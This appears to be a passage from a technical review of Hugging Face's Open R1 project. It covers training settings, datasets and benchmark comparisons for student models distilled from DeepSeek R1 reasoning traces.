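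Results from Ahmad and colleagues give some idea of the size of this problem. Their 32B model scored 61.7 on LiveCodeBench after training on 736,000 Python solutions and 60.6 after training on 356,000 C++ solutions. Their 14B model scored 59.4 and 54.2. Reasoning learned in C++ largely carried over to Python, at least in the larger model. Training on C++ gave higher IOI scores at both sizes, by 8 points for the 14B model and 23 for the 32B.

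**Packing hurt performance.** In sample packing, the training software joins examples end to end and cuts the result into chunks of equal length, to avoid wasting computation on padding short examples. A cut can separate a problem from most of its solution, so that the model trains on that part of the solution without the problem in its context. If cuts fall every $C$ tokens, they split an example of length $\ell$ with a probability of about $\ell / C$. For chunks of 32,768 tokens, that is 3% for a 1,000-token example but 61% for a 20,000-token trace. The model trained with packing could barely solve any LiveCodeBench problems, whereas the score without packing rose over several epochs before levelling off.

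Hugging Face suspects that the mismatch between C++ and Python exaggerated the difference, but packing was worse on every dataset the team tried. Packing also puts more examples into each batch, so training involves fewer weight updates per epoch unless the batch size is reduced. This could explain part of the difference.

Other teams packed their data and got good results. Ahmad and colleagues used packing with sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, and their best 7B model scored 51.3 on LiveCodeBench, about 10 points above OlympicCoder-7B. But they had far more data, all of it in Python, so their score doesn't show that packing is harmless. Ficek and colleagues packed sequences of up to 262,000 tokens. At that length, even simply cutting the data wherever a sequence fills up would split a 20,000-token trace only about 8% of the time. The Open R1 team tested packing and the learning rate again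 in May.

**A higher learning rate helped.** The learning rate sets how far each update moves the student's weights. The team had found 2e-5 (0.00002) good enough for most SFT on Qwen models, but chose 4e-5 for reasoning traces after finding that each doubling added almost 10 points on LiveCodeBench. An instruct model has already learned to answer briefly, so it may need larger changes before it writes long traces. Ahmad and colleagues tried five rates from 1e-5 to 1e-4 and chose 5e-5 for all their model sizes, which supports the team's choice.

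A learning rate only makes sense together with a batch size, and here Hugging Face's documents disagree. The March post gives a batch size of 128, while Hugging Face's *Model Card for OlympicCoder-7B* gives a total of 16. But the card also lists 2 examples per GPU, 8 GPUs and 8 accumulation steps (batches whose gradients the software adds up before each update), and

$$2 \times 8 \times 8 = 128.$$

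The card for the 32B model also lists a total batch size of 16, but 128 GPUs with one example each make 128, so the post is almost certainly right. Anyone who copied the card's figure would make eight times as many updates per epoch at the same learning rate.

Students did slightly but consistently better on traces that R1 wrote from the problem alone than on traces it wrote with the editorial, the official explanation of the solution, also in the prompt. Hugging Face had expected editorials to improve the traces and doesn't explain why they didn't. Perhaps R1 searches less when it already has the solution, which would leave the student with fewer examples of the searching it has to do at test time. The two sets may also have covered different problems, since many problems have no editorial.

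After SFT on programming problems, some models wrote long reasoning traces for programming questions but answered other questions in their old style. When asked what 1 + 1 is, one model answered 2 and then wrote a Python function for adding numbers. The team solved this by prefilling, in which the software starts each response with the tag that opens a reasoning trace. The model then discussed 1 + 1 at some length, including its binary form, before answering 2.

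The student had learned to start a reasoning trace only after programming problems, but when the opening tag is prefilled, it continues the trace in the same way for other questions. The evidence is a few informal examples without scores, although DeepSeek also prefills its own student models. Prefilling leaves the opening tag out of the generated text, so a reward for correct formatting would penalise every response. The model card therefore advises users to put the tag back or remove the prefill before reinforcement learning.

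The team trained the 7B model with 32,768 tokens of context on eight H100s. The 32B model ran out of memory beyond about 20,000 tokens, even on 128 H100s. About 20% of the traces were longer than that, and cutting them short removes the end of the reasoning and the final program. Adding GPUs did not help because Hugging Face's training libraries could not yet split a single trace across several GPUs. The team instead used 8-bit optimisers, which freed memory for longer traces.

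The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also takes up memory. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight. For 32.8 billion weights, these take about 262 GB at 32 bits each and 66 GB at 8 bits. Using 8 bits saves about 1.5 GB per GPU if the averages are spread evenly over 128 GPUs. The team combined an 8-bit version of Adam with FSDP, a method of dividing a model's weights and optimiser data among GPUs. This let them train on up to 22,528 tokens per trace, which cut the share of truncated traces to 9%. The team describes the two changes together, so it is unclear how much the 8-bit optimiser contributed alone. Ahmad and colleagues, whose software could split a trace across GPUs, trained their 32B model with the full 32,768 tokens.

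## One dataset for mathematics, code and science, and how it held up (May 2025 to 2026)

Hugging Face had released separate datasets for mathematics and programming before it released Mixture-of-Thoughts on 26 May 2025, which combines 350,000 R1 traces in mathematics, code and science. The team trained a single student model, OpenR1-Distill-7B, on all of them and compared it with DeepSeek's 7B model. The OpenThoughts project later tested both models and ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build such datasets.

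### Tuning each subject separately

The team designed the mixture using a method from Microsoft's report on its Phi-4-reasoning model, which finds the best data for each subject separately and then combines the results. This saves a lot of computing because five candidate datasets in each of three subjects make 125 possible mixtures, but tuning the subjects separately takes only 15 training runs.

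The method is safest when data for one subject has little effect on the others, but the effect can be large. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers to questions from one source at a time. The model trained on the best science source averaged 45.3 on two science tests, while the one trained on the top mathematics source averaged 45.6. One of the two tests, JEEBench, includes mathematics questions, which may explain part of this. Guha and colleagues say it is unclear whether such transfer persists in a mixed dataset.

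The team names ten experiments, most of them on training settings. It describes the outcomes in words for only the first three, so the last column below lists what the final recipe used.

| Experiments | What the team varied | Final recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | RoPE base frequency: 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 | 300,000 (no significant difference) |
| 4 to 6 | Learning rate on mathematics and on code: 1e-5, 2e-5 or 4e-5 | 4e-5 |
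| 7 and 8 | Packing or no packing, on mathematics | the published command does not turn packing on |
| 9 and 10 | All three subjects, or only mathematics and code | all three |

RoPE (rotary position embedding) is how the model represents each token's place in the text. It rotates pairs of numbers inside the model, and for a token at position $m$, pair $i$ turns by the angle

$$m \, b^{-2i/d},$$

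where $d$ is the count of numbers and $b$ is the base frequency. Raising $b$ slows the rotations. The team needed to go from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000, which is eight times as long. Raising $b$ from 10,000 to 100,000 already makes the slowest pairs turn almost ten times more slowly, so at the end of a long trace they have turned no further than they did in the original model's shorter texts. This may be why the three larger values worked equally well.

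Experiments 7 and 8 returned to packing, which had badly hurt the programming models in March. When Guha and colleagues tested packing, their model scored higher with it on GPQA Diamond (46.5 versus 34.7) but lower on AIME 2024 (18.7 versus 22.0). They suspect that Open R1's trouble came from cutting long traces into pieces. Their own software packs only shorter examples together and leaves long ones whole. Their test used a dataset with fairly short examples, so it is weak evidence about packing very long traces.

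### OpenR1-Distill-7B against DeepSeek's student

The team started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same base model DeepSeek had used, so this comparison is cleaner than the one in February. It trained the model for five epochs, or about 13,700 weight updates, on eight GPUs, with a learning rate of 4e-5, a batch size of 128 and up to 32,768 tokens per example. Guha and colleagues independently chose the same number of epochs, learning rate and batch size for datasets of about 3,000 to 32,000 examples, but doubled the learning rate and quadrupled the batch size for larger ones.

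Mixture-of-Thoughts has 350,000 examples, less than half of DeepSeek's 800,000, but the amount of training was similar. Counting repeats, five passes through Mixture-of-Thoughts add up to 1.75 million examples, compared with 1.6 to 2.4 million for DeepSeek's two or three passes.

| Test | Responses per question | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
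| MATH-500 | 4 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 16 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Hugging Face says that OpenR1-Distill-7B replicates the reasoning abilities of DeepSeek's distilled model. Its small leads on AIME and GPQA Diamond are consistent with a tie. The 1.4-point lead on AIME is within the sampling error for 64 responses per problem. The lead on GPQA Diamond is only 0.4 points, and Hugging Face had earlier measured DeepSeek's model at 50.5, which is 1.9 points below its score in the table, also with eight responses per question.

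The deficit on MATH-500 is larger than chance would explain. With four responses to each of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11 + 0.935 \times 0.065}{2000}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 points, and the gap is 4.5.

OpenR1-Distill-7B does much better in science than the team's February model, OpenR1-Qwen-7B, which was trained only on mathematics. Its GPQA Diamond score is 52.8, up from 42.4, and its AIME 2024 score is 52.7, up from 47.0. Its MATH-500 score is slightly lower, at 89.0, down from 90.6. The two models also differ in their starting point and number of epochs, so the new subjects may not explain all of the gains.

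The team tracked AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and an older version of LiveCodeBench during training. If it used those scores to choose among recipes, its final results on these tests are probably a little too high. Results from another team on more tests are therefore useful.

### OpenThoughts' test of both models

Guha and colleagues tested the two students on twelve benchmarks. OpenR1-Distill-7B averaged 47.2 and DeepSeek's student 42.9.

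| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.7 | 38.0 |
| AMC 2023 (school mathematics) | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 (school mathematics) | 25.7 | 25.0 |
| MATH-500 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 30.7 | 34.5 |
| CodeElo (programming contests) | 30.1 | 19.9 |
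| CodeForces | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.9 | 33.2 |
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 68.7 | 50.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.4 | 12.4 |

GPQA Diamond accounts for half of the difference in the averages, and JEEBench for another third. On the other ten tests, OpenR1-Distill-7B averages 43.9 and DeepSeek's student model 43.1.

The GPQA Diamond result for DeepSeek's student is suspect. Hugging Face measured the same weights at 52.4, and DeepSeek itself reported 49.1. OpenThoughts had measured about 46 with its own testing tool, according to its page for an earlier model, *OpenThinker-7B*. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so even a single run has a standard error of only about 3.5 points, and Guha and colleagues averaged three runs, so chance can't explain a gap of 19 points.

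The two teams used slightly different sampling settings. Hugging Face used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, while Guha and colleagues used 0.7 and allowed every token. But the prompt and the program that extracts the final answer can matter much more. When Guha and colleagues removed the system prompt (the standing instructions before a question) from an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model, its GPQA Diamond score fell from 55.9 to 23.2, about what random guessing would give on four-option questions. Its MATH-500 score barely changed, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 61.3 to 70.0. The model could evidently still reason, so perhaps it no longer gave its choices in a form the scoring program could read.

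In another of their experiments, one model scored 55.0 on MATH-500 with the default program for reading answers and 82.2 with Hugging Face's Math-Verify. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, likewise warn that strict answer extraction can confuse a missing answer with a wrong one. They argue that a score reflects the whole testing procedure, including the prompt and stopping rule, not just the model's weights.

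A formatting problem of this kind would explain why DeepSeek's student scored low on GPQA Diamond, though Guha and colleagues don't identify the cause. JEEBench also includes multiple-choice questions, so the same problem may have lowered the student's score there. The averages of 47.2 and 42.9 therefore overstate Open R1's advantage.

In programming, Guha and colleagues found DeepSeek's student ahead on both LiveCodeBench sets, whereas Hugging Face had found its own model 2 points ahead. The 3.8-point gap on the 369 newer problems is unlikely to be sampling noise, because Guha and colleagues averaged six runs. OpenR1-Distill-7B leads by 8 to 10 points on CodeElo and CodeForces, but the CodeForces test uses problems from Open R1's own collection, so the model may have trained on some of them or on many similar ones. The two students seem roughly equal in mathematics, while which one is better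 at programming depends on the test.

### Filtering answers at two model sizes

Guha and colleagues built their dataset in six steps: finding questions, mixing sources, filtering questions, sampling answers, filtering answers and choosing a teacher. For each option at each step, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests. They usually took the best option into the next step. This takes fewer training runs than testing every combination, but it can miss choices that only work well together.

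Their experiment on filtering answers avoids the main weakness of Open R1's March ablation, where the training sets differed in size. R1 wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, and the team applied each filter and then drew 31,600 examples from what was left. Training on a random half gave an average of 64.8 on mathematics tests, compared with 61.4 for answers that a GPT model had judged correct, so removing wrong answers gave no benefit even at equal size. The full 63,200 gave 65.6. The filter may have removed many of the hardest questions, where R1 makes the most mistakes. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the failing programs also came from harder problems.

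No filter clearly beat using every answer in code or science either, so Guha and colleagues left out answer filtering. In a separate programming experiment, they had GPT-4o-mini write tests for R1's Python solutions. A model trained on 16,000 examples filtered with these tests scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, against 38.5 for one trained on 16,000 unfiltered examples. Tests written by a small model may be wrong, so this is weak evidence about filtering with good tests.

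The choice of checker also mattered. Guha and colleagues filtered the first OpenThoughts dataset separately with a language model, which kept 114,000 examples, and with Math-Verify, which kept 83,000. Models trained on the two sets scored 89.0 and 82.2 respectively on MATH-500 when Math-Verify graded their answers. This supports Open R1's advice not to rely on Math-Verify alone, although the difference in dataset size may explain the gap.

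Filtering may be more useful for larger student models. In a study published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Guha and colleagues trained models of two sizes on the first OpenThoughts dataset, with and without verification.

| Student | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 62.1 |

Verification lowered the 7B model's average by 3.1 points and raised the 32B model's by 2.4. Verification discards examples, so the unverified set was presumably larger. A small model may gain more from the extra examples, while a larger one may copy the details of a faulty argument more closely. The 7B model's biggest loss, 5 points, was in science, but OpenThoughts had not verified the science answers, so wrong science answers can't explain that loss. The change in the mix of subjects or chance variation in a single training run might. Two pairs of models are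 too few to establish that the effect of filtering reverses with model size.

### More answers per question, and longer ones

R1 had written two to four responses to each problem for OpenR1-Math-220k. Guha and colleagues tested 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while keeping the total at 31,600 answers, so the 16-answer dataset needed only about 2,000 different questions. In science, with exact duplicates removed, 16 answers per question gave an overall average of 36.2, against 35.0 for one answer. In mathematics, four answers did best and 16 came second. They chose 16 for every subject because it let them build a larger dataset from a limited supply of good questions.

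They also found that a few good sources worked better than many. Code questions from the two best sources led to an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for questions from 16 sources. Within a source, the best way to filter questions was by difficulty for code, and by the length of a language model's response for mathematics and science. These results fit the Open R1 team's explanation for its weaker extended split.

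Long traces were also useful. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples and removed every trace longer than 8,192 tokens, the same limit that LUFFY had applied to Open R1's data. The student model's average over four tests fell from 51.4 to 42.3. The filtered set also had fewer examples, so trace length may not account for the whole drop. When they instead kept the long traces but deleted the passages that revisit earlier reasoning, the average trace shrank from 11,600 tokens to about 300 and the score fell to 26.3.

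### R1 as a teacher

All of Open R1's training traces come from R1 because the project reproduces the models DeepSeek distilled from R1. Other teacher models now look better if the only goal is to train the best student. Guha and colleagues had three models answer the same kinds of questions. Students trained on mathematics traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 for those trained on R1's traces and 49.0 for those trained on traces from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With code traces, QwQ-32B's lead over R1 on programming tests was smaller, at 29.5 to 27.2.

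R1 outscores QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, so QwQ-32B is not the better model overall. A strong model can also be a poor teacher. When Guha and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rewrite the answers in a set of 1,000 problems, a student model trained on them scored 40.0 on AIME 2024, against 56.7 with R1's answers. Open R1 could not have used the final version of QwQ-32B for its mathematics traces, because that version came out in March 2025, after the team had generated them.

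A larger comparison suggests the same conclusion. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three teacher models to the same 1.89 million questions, some of them from OpenR1-Math-220k. They regenerated each model's answer to a question until it passed an automatic check, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each teacher's answers.

| Test | AM-Thinking-v1 as teacher | Qwen3-235B as teacher | R1 as teacher |
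|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| MATH-500 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 59.6 | 57.0 |

The student trained on R1's outputs scored lowest on three of the four tests. Tian and colleagues developed the winning teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, themselves, so that result needs independent confirmation. They developed neither Qwen3 nor R1, and Qwen3's student beat R1's by more than 8 points on both years of AIME.

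Every answer had passed the check, so the share of wrong answers can't account for the differences. Average length doesn't either, since traces from AM-Thinking-v1 and R1 both averaged just under 3,800 tokens. Tian and colleagues point to perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a response of $T$ tokens with total loss $L$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}.$$

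AM-Thinking-v1's traces had an average perplexity of 2.5, compared with 2.9 for R1's and 3.0 for Qwen3's. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model gave each token a probability of about 0.4 (as a geometric mean). Perhaps students learn more from traces that resemble what they would write themselves. That might also explain why a Qwen student learned well from QwQ-32B. But perplexity can't explain everything, because R1's traces were slightly easier to predict than Qwen3's and still produced a weaker student on most tests.

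Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B to write the 1.2 million examples in their final dataset. OpenThinker3-7B, the student they trained on it, averaged 55.3 over the twelve tests, 8.1 points above OpenR1-Distill-7B, but it also had more than three times as much training data and a different starting model. The previous version of the dataset took about 600,000 of its million examples from OpenR1-Math. Guha and colleagues say a 32B model trained on that version was the first to match DeepSeek's 32B student using public reasoning data.

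### The project after May 2025

Hugging Face declared step one of its plan complete with the May release, which is the last entry in the repository's news list. It has not reported completing step two (pure reinforcement learning) or step three (the full series of stages).

The repository does contain many of the tools for step two. It has example recipes for small models and a GRPO script that can train across several machines. Another tool measures how often a model solves each problem, so users can remove those it always or never solves, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. The repository still describes the project as a work in progress.
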